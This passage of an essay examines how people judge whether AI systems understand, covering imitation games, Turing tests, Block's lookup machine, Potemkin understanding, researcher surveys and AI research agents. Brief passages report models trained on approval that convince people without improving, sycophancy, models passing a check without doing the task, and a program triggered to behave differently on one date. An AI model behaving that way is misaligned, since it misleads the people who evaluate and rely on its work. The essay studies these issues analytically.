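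The first trial was small, with seven questions and one rival, and a judge who said "I can't tell" may not have tried very hard. A second trial, in 2015, was more informative. A physicist at Cardiff set eight new questions, such as how a tenfold increase in laser power would affect a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies. Three gravitational-wave physicists answered them, as did three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew Collins's work, and Collins himself. The markers received all 72 answers in random order and scored each from 1 ("does not know GW physics") to 4 ("knows GW physics"), so each respondent could score at most 32. Group scores are averages.

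| Who answered | Marks from four gravitational-wave physicists | Marks from two social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marks from two other social scientists | Marks from Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above the astronomers, who worked down the corridor and had sat through the seminars. General scientific knowledge was evidently not enough to pass, and it was not enough to judge the answers either. When Collins later asked a particle physicist and an optical physicist from another university to mark the answers, they gave the specialists an average of 22 and everyone else, including Collins, an average of 18. The social scientists with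 no connection to his work gave all four groups nearly the same mark.

Collins gave himself 28, the highest mark in the table. On one question, about why engineers might build a detector underground, he was convinced that the physicists were wrong. He thought the main reason was to escape small changes in gravity that wind causes by altering the density of the air. After many enquiries he discovered that this had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but that physicists had since concluded that the serious problem came from tiny ripples in the ground. His confidence did not help him detect the error, which he would probably have avoided if he had still been having lunch with the physicists.

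Collins, Evans and colleagues ran similar games on other subjects. Their *Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reports that judges could not distinguish full practitioners from people who had thoroughly absorbed the group's language, but could distinguish them from people who had not. According to the team's own description in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008), the best-known of these experiments found that colour-blind people, who had heard others talk about colour all their lives, could pass as people with normal colour vision. Blind people were also much better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind.

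Anyone who thinks that understanding colour requires seeing it will say the judges gave the colour-blind players too much credit. The judges tested whether the players could talk about colour as other people do. That ability is a large part of what we usually mean by understanding colour words, but passing the test does not show that the players knew what red looks like.

Collins doubts that a language model could do what he did. He regards human intelligence as a property of societies, not individuals. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports a recent argument by Collins and Thorne that scientists decide which papers to take seriously by drawing on knowledge that forms in the spoken conversation of small expert groups, and that language models cannot currently reach that knowledge.

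A good example is a paper that the physicist Joe Weber published in 1996, claiming to have found a link between gravitational waves and bursts of gamma rays. Collins asked members of the field about it and found that none of them had read it, because Weber had lost his credibility. To an outsider the paper looks like a candidate for a Nobel Prize, and in 2015 it passed the automatic screening of physics' main online archive. A model that had access only to the paper might rate it as highly. But Collins has since written the story down, so a model can now learn about Weber from text, as it learns everything else. To test the general claim, researchers could enter a model in the game and have physicists ask it which recent papers they can safely ignore.

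### Judges who are not experts

Most people who are impressed by a chatbot are more like the social scientists in the third column than the physicists in the first. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen published the results of a Turing test with judges like these. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then said which was the person.

The researchers told some of the models to play an introverted young person who knew a lot about internet culture. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73% of its games when it had these instructions, more often than they picked the real person. They took Meta's Llama 3.1 for the human in 56% of its games, which was not significantly different from an even chance. The figure was 23% for ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a user's statements back into questions, and 21% for GPT-4o.

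Models can evidently pass as people in a short chat. But the scores are a poor measure of understanding, because ELIZA did slightly better than GPT-4o, even though only GPT-4o could explain photosynthesis or correct a contract. When Jones and Bergen left out the instructions to play a character, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. Those instructions made the model sound more like someone the judges might meet, but added nothing to its knowledge of the world.

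Results also depend on the procedure. Another team followed Turing's description more closely and set no time limit, and all but one of the participants correctly identified the machine. But the machine was GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, so the extra time may not explain the difference.

A judge in a Turing test is trying to identify the human, so a model can give itself away by knowing too much. It would lose, for example, if it instantly gave the capital gains tax rules of four countries. In Collins's game, the judges are looking for someone who knows the physics, so the pretender gains nothing by hiding what he knows. The oral exam Turing imagined, in which a machine answers questions about its sonnet, is closer to Collins's game than to five minutes of small talk.

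### A machine that looks everything up

Expert judges might still pass something that understands nothing. Searle's Chinese Room was meant to show this, but it relies on what the man in the room can tell about himself. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that raises the same possibility without relying on introspection.

Block's programmers choose a maximum length for a conversation, say an hour. They then write out every conversation of that length in which one party's replies make sense, whatever the other party types. The machine works like this:

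1. The judge types a remark, A.
2. The machine searches its list for a conversation that begins with A and prints the reply that follows, B.
3. The judge types another remark, C.
4. The machine searches for a conversation that begins with A, B, C and prints the next reply.
5. It continues in this way until the hour is over.

Block imagined a machine whose replies are as sensible as its programmers could make them, so no judge could expose it in an hour-long test. But the machine only finds strings of letters and copies them. Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence its replies showed was the programmers'.

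Nobody could build Block's machine. If a judge could make any of 1,000 sensible remarks at each of 20 turns, the programmers would need 1,000²⁰, or 10⁶⁰, conversations, far more than the roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms in the Earth. This doesn't affect Block's argument, because he was attacking the claim that intelligence consists in the capacity to produce sensible replies. That claim is false if the machine is conceivable and has the capacity but not the intelligence.

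One reply is that the machine has a narrower ability than a person, because it stops after an hour. But Block can give it a longer list, and the reply begins to look like a quibble when the list covers a lifetime. A follower of Wittgenstein has a better answer, which is that we judge performance in its circumstances, and learning that every reply came from a list is like learning that the pupil had memorised the answer sheet. Anyone who gives this answer concedes that performance alone does not settle whether the machine understands.

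Block's example is a much weaker objection to the evidential claim that good conversation is a sign of understanding. As Stuart Shieber argued in 2007, the impossible size of the list helps defend this claim. A real machine has limited storage, so if it copes with enough unpredictable questions, it cannot be looking up whole conversations, though it may be using some other shortcut.

### When more tests are enough

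The two programs whose scores divided the scientists imagined by Chen and colleagues are a small version of the same problem. Both predict how far an object will fall in a given number of seconds. LOOK-UP contains a table of measurements for certain times. EQUATION calculates the distance from Newtonian physics:

d = ½ × g × t²

Here t is the time in seconds and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared. For two seconds the answer is 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, whereas the table records real falls through air. On a test made up mostly of times in the table, LOOK-UP answers 83% of the questions correctly and EQUATION answers 76%.

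If the examiners now ask about 2.5 seconds, which is not in the table, EQUATION answers 30.6 metres and LOOK-UP has no answer. A test of only new times would reverse the ranking. Someone with an ability-based account can therefore agree that EQUATION understands falling objects better, without looking inside either program.

A slightly better LOOK-UP would average the entries for two and three seconds and answer about 32 metres, which is close. To expose it, the examiners would then need to ask about a time well beyond the end of the table. They should also doubt EQUATION. If they drop a feather in an ordinary room, EQUATION will predict that it falls 19.6 metres in two seconds, which is far too much. At best, it understands how things fall when air makes little difference. From these further tests, the examiners have learned both which program is better and how much understanding they can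 claim for it.

Wider testing works when examiners can name the shortcut they suspect and produce cases where it would fail. For example, they can write new questions if a model may have seen the old ones, or reword the questions if it may be relying on telltale words, as models have done on flawed benchmarks.

Judging by performance fails when nobody can test the cases that matter. Two programs for controlling a nuclear reactor might behave the same on every ordinary day and in every simulated accident, but differently in an accident that nobody has thought of. A program might also contain an instruction to behave differently on one particular date. Engineers would have to examine how the programs work to find such differences in advance.

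Inspecting a network's internals is an imperfect remedy, because researchers often work out what the network represents from patterns in its performance. The internal evidence may therefore not be independent of the performance evidence.

### Tests made for people

A school exam with a dozen questions can be a good test of a pupil because the teacher knows the mistakes pupils typically make and sets questions that will reveal them. In 2025 Marina Mancoridis and colleagues argued that the same exam may be worthless for a language model, which may go wrong in ways no pupil does.

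Their argument starts with a concept, such as the haiku, and the correct way, f\*, of sorting all poems into haikus and others. People who misunderstand the concept sort poems in other ways, perhaps by counting any three-line poem as a haiku. H is the set of all the ways people might sort them. A good exam is a small set of questions chosen so that anyone whose way of sorting is in H, and who agrees with f\* on those questions, agrees with f\* on every poem. A person who passes therefore understands the concept. But this inference assumes that the candidate's way of sorting is in H. If a model's is not, it can pass the exam and still get a poem wrong that no human who passed would get wrong.

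Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly put up to impress Catherine the Great. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme and then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When they asked whether the two words rhymed, the model correctly said no.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to classify examples of the concept, write its own, and edit existing ones. They scored failures on a scale where 0 means no mistakes and 1 means no better than chance. The average was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for each of the other two tasks. Guessing would get half of the classifications right, so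 0.55 means that a little over a quarter were wrong.

These results justify distrusting definitions as evidence of understanding, but they give weaker support to the comparison with people. The argument describes an ideal exam, and real exams are less reliable. Many students can define a mathematical group but fail to recognise one, which is why Avigad's lecturer expects them to do both. Showing that the gap is peculiar to machines would require giving people the same tasks.

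Some failures may also have causes largely unrelated to the concept. Language models receive text in chunks that do not correspond to letters or syllables, which makes syllables harder to count. Similarly, a man who knows what a sonnet is but cannot hear the stresses in Italian will misjudge Italian sonnets, but we would not conclude that he had only pretended to know.

The gap also varied between models. In another experiment, models produced an example of a concept and then judged whether it fit the concept. On a scale where 0 means no contradictions and 1 means chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, both trained to write out their reasoning before answering, scored 0.04 and 0.03. Much stronger models have appeared since, so quoting the 2025 averages as facts about language models in general would be a mistake.

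More recent evidence suggests that explanation and performance can still diverge in both directions. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, gave language models two kinds of technical task. The first was to choose settings for a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, so that the program ran faster. The models could see little of what caused a speed-up, and their choices worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were correct. The second was to choose settings for training a neural network, where the models could see much more of what was going wrong. They often diagnosed the problem correctly and then failed to fix it, and their explanations were correct 30 percentage points more often than their choices worked.

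The sizes of these effects are very uncertain, because there were only two kinds of task and the margin of error puts the total swing anywhere from 33 to 91 points. But the two kinds of failure call for different tests. An examiner who asked only for explanations would have overrated the models that could not fix the network and underrated those that sped up the program.

Chacón Sartori concludes that a system deserves credit for understanding only if its explanation is coherent, fits the facts, and is the basis on which it acts. The last condition is about the system's own reasoning. An examiner who accepts this condition can't just take the system's word that it has been met, and has to change the facts cited in the explanation and see whether the action changes too.

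### Training for the judges' approval

Self-reports lose their value as evidence when developers reward a model for making them. Judges' approval can lose its value in the same way when developers train a model on people's ratings. The model learns to give good answers if the raters can recognise them, but otherwise it may learn to give answers that only look good.

How much an approval is worth depends on how often judges approve of systems that do not understand:

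odds of understanding after approval = odds before × (chance of approval if it understands ÷ chance of approval if it does not)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that judges approve of 90% of the systems that understand a subject and 20% of those that do not. The ratio of these rates is 4.5, so if a system was as likely as not to understand beforehand, approval raises the probability that it understands to 82%. Now suppose that developers train all the systems to please these judges, who then approve of 95% of those that understand and 76% of those that do not. Approval is now more common but much weaker evidence of understanding, because the ratio falls to 1.25 and approval raises the probability from 50% to only 56%.

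In a 2024 study, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and then had people with limited time judge whether the models' answers were correct. The training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about long passages and 18 for programming problems.

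Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They also mention sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them even when the users are wrong. A sycophantic model is especially hard to judge in conversation because it adjusts to what the judge seems to believe.

New judges help only if they have different weaknesses from the old ones. A model that has learned to impress lay raters with confident prose will probably also impress lay people who had no part in its training. A gravitational-wave physicist is more likely to notice that the prose is wrong. But Collins was puzzled that one of his two outside physicists had clearly distinguished him from the specialists, and wondered whether that physicist was responding to style. People often don't know what has influenced them, as the study of stockings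 showed, so a judge who says she ignored style may be mistaken.

Some pupils also learn to please examiners without learning the subject. Teachers respond by setting tasks where pleasing the examiner doesn't help, such as writing a program that runs or making a forecast that comes true. Developers can train models on results like these too, and a model may then find a way to pass a particular check without doing the task. But a new check of the same kind will usually expose this, because the result doesn't depend on persuading anyone.

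### Understanding that people cannot recognise

Judges can also fail a candidate who understands. Queloz and Beckmann explain how this might happen with machines by asking why people have a concept of understanding. We constantly need to know whom to trust and learn from. We want to know who will succeed in unfamiliar conditions, but we seldom see more than a few of a person's past successes. So we look for signs that the person grasps how the parts of a subject connect, because people who do can usually cope with something new.

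In their view, to understand a subject is to have an internal model of these connections that makes it possible to predict and compress information about it. Someone who reports the weather every hour could send 24 symbols a day, "R" for rain or "D" for dry. If she knows that a cold front brings six hours of rain, she need only send the hour at which it starts, along with any exceptions. In general, a model M compresses a set of data D when

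L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D)

L(M) is the length of the model's description, L(D|M) is the length of the description of the data given the model, and L(D) is the length of the data written out in full. A good model has a small L(D|M) because it makes the data unsurprising.

A learner has to balance the two terms on the left. Queloz and Beckmann represent the aim as minimizing L(D|M) + λL(M) for future data, where λ is the weight the learner gives to keeping the model short. People have good reasons to give brevity a lot of weight, because they have to remember what they know, show it quickly to those who might rely on them, and teach it. For example, a teacher can pass on Kepler's three laws of planetary motion in an afternoon, but not the decades of observations behind them.

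A network trained only to predict accurately has far less need for a short model. Queloz and Beckmann expect such training to produce what they call opaque understanding, which has great predictive power but is too complex for anyone to read. They place many current deep learning systems and large climate models in this category.

A network that predicts water levels in a harbour might be right even about storms unlike any in its records. It might also correctly predict the effect of a new breakwater before engineers build it, yet give useless explanations. A panel of oceanographers would pass it if they looked only at its predictions, but fail it in an oral exam. If Queloz and Beckmann are right, the network may well understand the harbour, but on Brandom's account it does not, because it cannot give reasons for its claims.

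Saying that a machine's understanding is opaque is too easy a defence on its own, because it could excuse any failure. The harbour network deserves the benefit of the doubt because it has succeeded in new conditions, which a table of past tides could not do. Its mistakes are also informative if they follow a pattern. For example, if it underestimates the water level whenever the wind is from the north, the engineers can infer that it has most of the harbour right and something about the wind wrong. Queloz and Beckmann say that a system without understanding fails erratically.

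Judging understanding by performance is sensible for people, whose mistakes we know how to interpret. It is less reliable for machines, whose mistakes may follow a pattern that no examiner recognises and so look random. Mancoridis and colleagues gave the same reason for distrusting machines' successes. Queloz and Beckmann don't think good predictions are enough to show understanding either, because a system may be exploiting shallow regularities in its data. They want to know what structure the system has captured, which is harder to find out when the system is more opaque.

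In the meantime, the harbour master can rely on the network to predict tomorrow's high water as long as she keeps checking its forecasts against the tide gauge, but she would be unwise to use it to train her pilots.

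## Whose standards count when people disagree

One oceanographer might judge that the harbour network understands because its forecasts are right, while a colleague judges that it doesn't because it cannot explain them. Both apply standards that oceanographers use on one another. Telling them to go by what their community accepts would not help, because they belong to that community and disagree. Anyone who judges understanding by public criteria needs a way to handle such disagreements, which are common with language models.

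### How far opinion is divided

The best-known evidence of disagreement is a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, who split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports that 51% agreed it could, while 67% agreed for models that also learn from images or other data. Only 36% thought that text-only tests could measure a model's understanding. These results are now dated, because the survey ran months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

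The 51% figure is based on 327 of the 480 people who completed the survey, those who had recently published at least twice in the field's main venues. It also depends on where they worked: 61% agreed in the United States, compared with 31% in Europe. Researchers in the United States made up 58% of the sample but only about 35% of the field's professional association. If the sample had matched the association, with the same rates of agreement inside and outside the United States, overall agreement would have been roughly 45%.

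A later survey shows how hard such answers are to interpret. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (Højer, Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues, 2025) reports complete answers from 303 researchers in several fields, collected between November 2024 and January 2025. When asked which features of intelligence current language models lacked, 36% ticked language understanding. Højer and colleagues take this as a sign that opinion has changed since 2022. But 47% of respondents did not tick embodiment, which ChatGPT obviously lacks, so an empty box does not mean the respondent thought the models had that feature. Also, the 2022 question was about what a model could do in principle, not about existing systems.

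Only 29% of these researchers called current systems intelligent, and more of them attributed intelligence to ants than to chatbots. About 56% of students said the systems were intelligent, while 77% of senior researchers said they were not. Researchers who wanted to build intelligent systems were more likely to think such systems already existed.

Some researchers also include inner experience in their standard. In the same survey, 35% considered consciousness relevant to intelligence, and 63% said language models lacked it. The question was about intelligence, but some of these people probably think the same about understanding. So someone who proposes using a community's standard cannot assume the community has rejected the introspective criterion.

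Members of the public seem to rely more on behaviour. In April 2026, Mathur, Liang and colleagues surveyed 200 American adults for *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026). Respondents readily credited AI agents with social intelligence, mostly citing what the agents did rather than any belief that the agents had intentions. But they had read a definition of social intelligence first, and social intelligence covers only part of what people mean by understanding.

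Such judgments can also be easy to influence. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes an experiment in which some participants watched less than five minutes of video about language models before rating them. Videos that presented the models as companions affected which mental capacities people attributed to them. Years of advertising can presumably have a larger effect than a short video. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) complain that products encourage users to see a mind at work by displaying labels such as "reflecting" or "evaluating" while preparing an answer. Their complaint is reasonable, though they also assume that language models do not understand meaning, which is disputed.

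### Facts, bars and meanings

Suppose two pharmacists disagree about whether a model understands drug interactions. If they disagree about how many of 100 dangerous combinations it caught, they can settle that by running the test again. If they agree that it caught 95, they may still disagree about whether that is enough, because one is thinking of a student's exam and the other of the patients who might take the combinations it missed. Even if they agree on the score and on what score is enough, they may still disagree because one of them thinks that nothing can understand illness unless it can feel ill.

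More testing helps when the pharmacists disagree about the model's score. If they disagree about how high that score must be, the disagreement often disappears once they say what they want the model for. Neither step helps if they mean different things by "understand".

In *Do Zombies Understand?*, Goldstein and Stanovsky (2024) isolate the dispute over what "understanding" means by imagining a chatbot called Z, which excels on every possible benchmark but seems to have no subjective experience. People still disagree about whether Z understands. Goldstein and Stanovsky conclude that the two sides define understanding differently, and that their definitions differ most on the role of consciousness.

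If so, the sides may simply be talking past each other, like two people who use "bank" for different things. The philosopher W. B. Gallie described another possibility in "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956). He thought that people could have a genuine dispute about the proper use of a word such as "art" or "democracy" even though no argument would ever end it. He gave seven conditions for such a concept:

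- The word praises some kind of achievement.
- The achievement has several parts.
- People can describe it differently by giving the parts different weight.
- New circumstances can change what counts as the achievement, in ways nobody can predict.
- Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word, and defends its own use against theirs.
- All sides trace their use back to an original example whose authority they accept.
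- Their competition helps to keep the original achievement alive or to develop it.

"Understanding" meets the first five conditions well. The word expresses praise, and it covers explaining, predicting, noticing mistakes and many other abilities, which people rank differently. Machines have changed the circumstances in which we apply it. The sides also know that they disagree. Respondents in 2022 guessed, on average, that 49% of their colleagues would say a text-only model could understand, which was very close to the true figure.

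The last two conditions fit less well. Both sides accept that a competent physicist understands physics, so she might serve as the original example. But she has the abilities, the experience and the history all together, so her example does not show which of them matters. It is also unclear whether arguing about Z helps anyone understand physics better.

A more ordinary explanation of the dispute is that these features nearly always came together until recently, so nobody had to choose between them. Something similar happened to the word "mother". Until doctors could transfer an embryo from one woman to another, the woman who supplied the egg was always the woman who gave birth. Once they could be different women, people had to decide which one they meant, and the answer could differ between a birth certificate and a genetic test. Gallie was right that argument may not produce agreement,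 but people can still find sensible ways to proceed when they disagree.

### Two rejected papers

A recent experiment is a good test of these approaches. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) took the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet public. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect that a model designed for tabular data is receiving data unlike its training data.

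Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, additional computing power for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then marked the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired failing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. But the authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agent working on tables tried a few signals inside the model, found that they did not help, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who marked that paper, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy". Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

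Someone impressed by the engineering might say the agents understood AI research, while someone who had read the papers might say they did not.

### Narrowing the claim

One way to handle the disagreement is to replace the broad claim that the agents "understood AI research" with narrower ones. Two such claims are that the agents could set up and run experiments on an unfamiliar question without help, and that they could not tell when an experiment was too weak to answer it. People who disagree about the broad claim can accept both of these.

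Reid and Vempala (2024) took this approach in *Does GPT Really Get It?*, which asks whether language models understand algorithms. They proposed levels of understanding and tested them on undergraduate and graduate students before applying them to several generations of GPT. Readers who would require a different level before saying that a model understands can still use the results.

The main objection is that people tend to read narrow claims as broader ones. Jing (2026), in *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?*, imagines a historical report whose citations are all genuine and support the statements attached to them, but whose main causal judgment repeats another historian's without reconsidering the evidence against it. The report deserves to pass a citation check, but a platform or a later paper may then treat that pass as proof that the report has established a historical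 interpretation. Jing calls this "standing substitution" and recommends that evaluators state what a pass permits others to conclude and what would count as failure.

People could exaggerate the agents' results in the same way. A company could turn "did all the engineering" into "does AI research", and a critic could turn two rejections into "AI cannot do research". Jing's advice makes such exaggerations easier to expose but does not prevent them.

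A claim can also become so narrow that it is no longer about understanding, as when "The model answered these 40 questions correctly" gives only a score. We say someone understands a subject partly because we expect her to cope with questions she hasn't been asked before, so a useful narrow claim should still predict something about new cases.

### Deferring to experts

Kirgis and colleagues had good reasons to leave the verdict to people who had spent months on the same questions. Conference reviewers are often not specialists in the papers they receive. NeurIPS tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same papers to two committees, which disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

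The original authors knew the questions better, but they were not neutral. They had already answered the questions in their own way, they knew that an AI system had written the papers, and those who marked the papers are also coauthors of the study. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this, and add that some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably. Some of the papers' faults, such as exceeding the nine-page limit, are obvious without expert help. Other AI systems that reviewed the drafts also raised many of the same criticisms as the original authors, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems, because both papers were bad and the systems might have rejected good ones too.

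More fundamentally, we have to choose the experts, and that choice can decide the answer. A machine-learning researcher is an expert on whether an experiment is sound, but not necessarily on whether understanding requires consciousness. An engineer, a neuroscientist and a philosopher may give three different answers about Z, and no further expert can tell us which of them to believe.

Experts may also have a financial interest. The people who know most about a commercial model often work for its developer, which can choose the tests it publishes. Independent researchers also make mistakes. Lack and colleagues cite a systematic review of studies that claimed AI had outperformed clinicians, very few of which were designed well enough to support that claim. A whole field can also be wrong, as mathematicians were about Kempe's proof.

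Deferring to experts therefore works best for disputes about facts. Experts who know what the work requires can also help decide how high to set the bar for understanding, but they cannot settle what the word "understanding" means.

### Reporting the spread of judgments

Michael and colleagues warn that a majority vote cannot resolve the issues in their survey. Researchers can report the full range of judgments instead of declaring one side right. If five judges give a system 9 out of 10 and five give it 1, the average is the same as if all ten had given it 5, but researchers should investigate why the first panel disagreed.

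Besides the two rejections, Kirgis and colleagues report that the authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 4 for quality, but 3 and 2 for originality. Before the experiment, the median forecast among twelve collaborators was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Afterwards the coauthors still disagreed about what had gone wrong: some blamed a lack of creativity, some blamed poor judgment, and others thought the agents had become locked into their early conclusions. Each explanation suggests a different way to build a better agent.

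Critics can say that this approach leads to relativism. If some people think a model understands medicine and others do not, reporting the spread of opinion may suggest that the two views are equally good. It also doesn't settle the question for a hospital that must soon decide whether to use the model.

The charge of relativism is only partly fair, because people can disagree about a question that has a right answer. Two surveyors may measure a field differently, but its area isn't a matter of opinion. Still, a list of verdicts without reasons doesn't show which judges were careful. A better report would include what each judge saw, why she reached her verdict and what would change her mind. The hospital would still have to make the decision itself, but it could see, for instance, that every judge who had tested the model on children's doses had failed it.

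### Accepting several senses

The two sides may both be right. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, argue that much criticism of language models wrongly assumes that understanding is a single thing. In their example, someone who can use the word "door" correctly in sentences has structural understanding, and someone who can point to a door has referential understanding. Social understanding involves grasping what a speaker wants. If a man carrying a heavy box calls out "door!", a listener who replies "yes, it is" knows what a door is but has missed what the man wants. Sahlgren and Carlsson suggest a fourth kind, performative understanding, which is the ability to carry out, or at least attempt, the action a sentence describes.

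They also show how insisting on one kind of understanding can mislead us. If understanding meant recognising a speaker's intentions, a simple scripted program that books restaurant tables might understand language better than a model that reads almost as well as a person.

Goldstein and Stanovsky offer two working definitions that explicitly address consciousness. Nguyen suggests that debates about intelligence would be clearer if each aspect of it had its own name. On this approach, we can say without contradiction that the research agents had a practical understanding of how to run experiments but lacked an evaluative understanding of which results were worth having.

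Anyone can rescue a failed claim that a system understands by inventing a new sense of "understand". They could say, for example, that a thermostat understands temperature in a sense that applies to thermostats. To prevent this, whoever proposes a sense should say what would count as failing to understand in that sense, and what success would allow us to predict. "Practical understanding of experiments" passes this test, since an agent that had it should be able to repair an experiment it has not seen before.

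Separating the senses also has a drawback. We expect a colleague who explains a method well to be able to use it, and the single word "understands" reflects that expectation. Someone who hears that a model "understands" may make the same inference, even if the speaker meant only one sense. The speaker therefore has to name the sense every time, which advertisers have little reason to do.

### Asking what the concept is for

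Another approach is to ask why people have a concept of understanding. In *What's the Point of Knowledge?* (2019), the philosopher Michael Hannon suggests that we use it to pick out good explainers. A traveller can find out when the bus leaves from anyone with the right information, but to find out why it is always late on Fridays, she needs someone who understands the traffic.

The research agents did badly by this standard. David Africa, one of the original authors, found his agent's paper so dense and full of qualifications that it was often hard to tell what the agent had done. But unclear writing seems to be a separate fault from the weak experiments. Some excellent researchers write terrible papers, and we do not say that they fail to understand their subject. Language models have also made good explanations a less reliable sign of other abilities, so a concept of understanding based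 on explaining well may pick out the wrong systems.

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) apply to AI systems their view that the concept of understanding helps people decide whom to trust. They imagine a doctor who has asked a model about a puzzling case. The model scored 95% on a test of diagnosis, but it may have used shortcuts that will fail here. She could look at its record on similar cases, but which cases are similar depends on what is causing the illness, which is what she wants to find out. She needs to know whether something in the model tracks how the disease works and will keep doing so in a new case. Queloz and Beckmann argue that even if she avoids the word "understanding", she will end up using the concept under another name.

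They propose changing the concept of understanding to suit language models, so that a model understands a task when it has sound internal mechanisms for it, uses them reliably in the right cases, and those mechanisms control its answer. Researchers can sometimes check this. When Claude 3.5 Haiku read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and pain in the upper abdomen, it suggested asking about disturbed vision. Researchers found that it had internally represented preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. When they suppressed that representation, it instead suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which fitted a rival diagnosis.

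The requirement about control matters because a model contains many mechanisms that work in parallel, some much better than others. A model may give a poor answer because it used a bad mechanism even though it also has a good one. Something similar happened in the research experiment, but between whole AI systems rather than inside a network. The reviewing systems pointed out that the examples were hand-picked, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of finding better examples. A laboratory could reasonably trust such an agent to run experiments but not to interpret the results.

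This approach gives the most useful advice, but critics can say that it answers a different question. An engineer may trust a steel cable under a new load because she knows its internal structure, but she does not think the cable understands anything. Queloz and Beckmann have shown that the doctor needs some way to tell when success will carry over to new cases, but not that whatever meets this need is understanding. A person who thinks understanding requires experience will say that they have described trustworthiness rather than understanding.

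People also have different purposes. A developer wants a product that customers like, a patient wants safe treatment, and a philosopher may want to know whether there is another mind in the world. Even if each purpose has its own standard, choosing a convenient purpose doesn't let anyone pass any system they like, because they can't simply decide whether the system serves that purpose. A developer can set a test for its own use and call what the test measures "understanding", but that doesn't make the test adequate for a hospital that treats children.

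### When the test is at fault

People sometimes change their standards because they discover a mistake in a test. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, with automatic tests that check each solution. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) and the news site The Decoder report that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. These faults lowered models' scores, but OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which raised their scores.

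In June 2026, Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, after finding errors in 42% of them.

OpenAI had an interest in the outcome of its audit, since its models compete on the benchmark. But a programmer can check the audit by writing a correct solution to one of the problems and seeing whether the test rejects it. People can agree that a test should accept correct answers without agreeing on what "understanding" means. Anyone who relied on the old scores to judge whether a system understands may need to revise that judgment, even if their standard hasn't changed.

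### Proofs that nobody has understood

Mathematicians have long found some correct results unsatisfying. The 1976 proof of the four-colour theorem relied on a computer to check a large number of cases. William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), thought the controversy that followed arose because mathematicians wanted to understand why the theorem was true, as well as know that it was, and had little to do with doubts about the proof.

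Checking a proof can be separate from understanding it. In 1998, Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres. After years of work, the referees could say only that they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and his collaborators then rewrote the proof so that a computer could check every step, and finished in 2014. If somebody has confirmed that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the theorem, such a check removes almost all doubt about the reasoning, but it doesn't give anyone the idea behind the proof.

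AI systems now produce proofs much faster than people can read them. In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it had not released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A mathematician might accept one of the checked theorems and still say that nobody understands it yet. Mathematicians wanted the same kind of understanding in 1976, when a computer helped prove the four-colour theorem, so she could hardly have invented the demand to deny a machine credit.

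Her complaint is also about people's understanding, not the model's. To test whether the model understands the theorem, she could ask it which assumption it could weaken, or whether the same method proves a related result, and check its answers. The model might answer well even if no person had yet followed the proof.

### Raising the bar after a success

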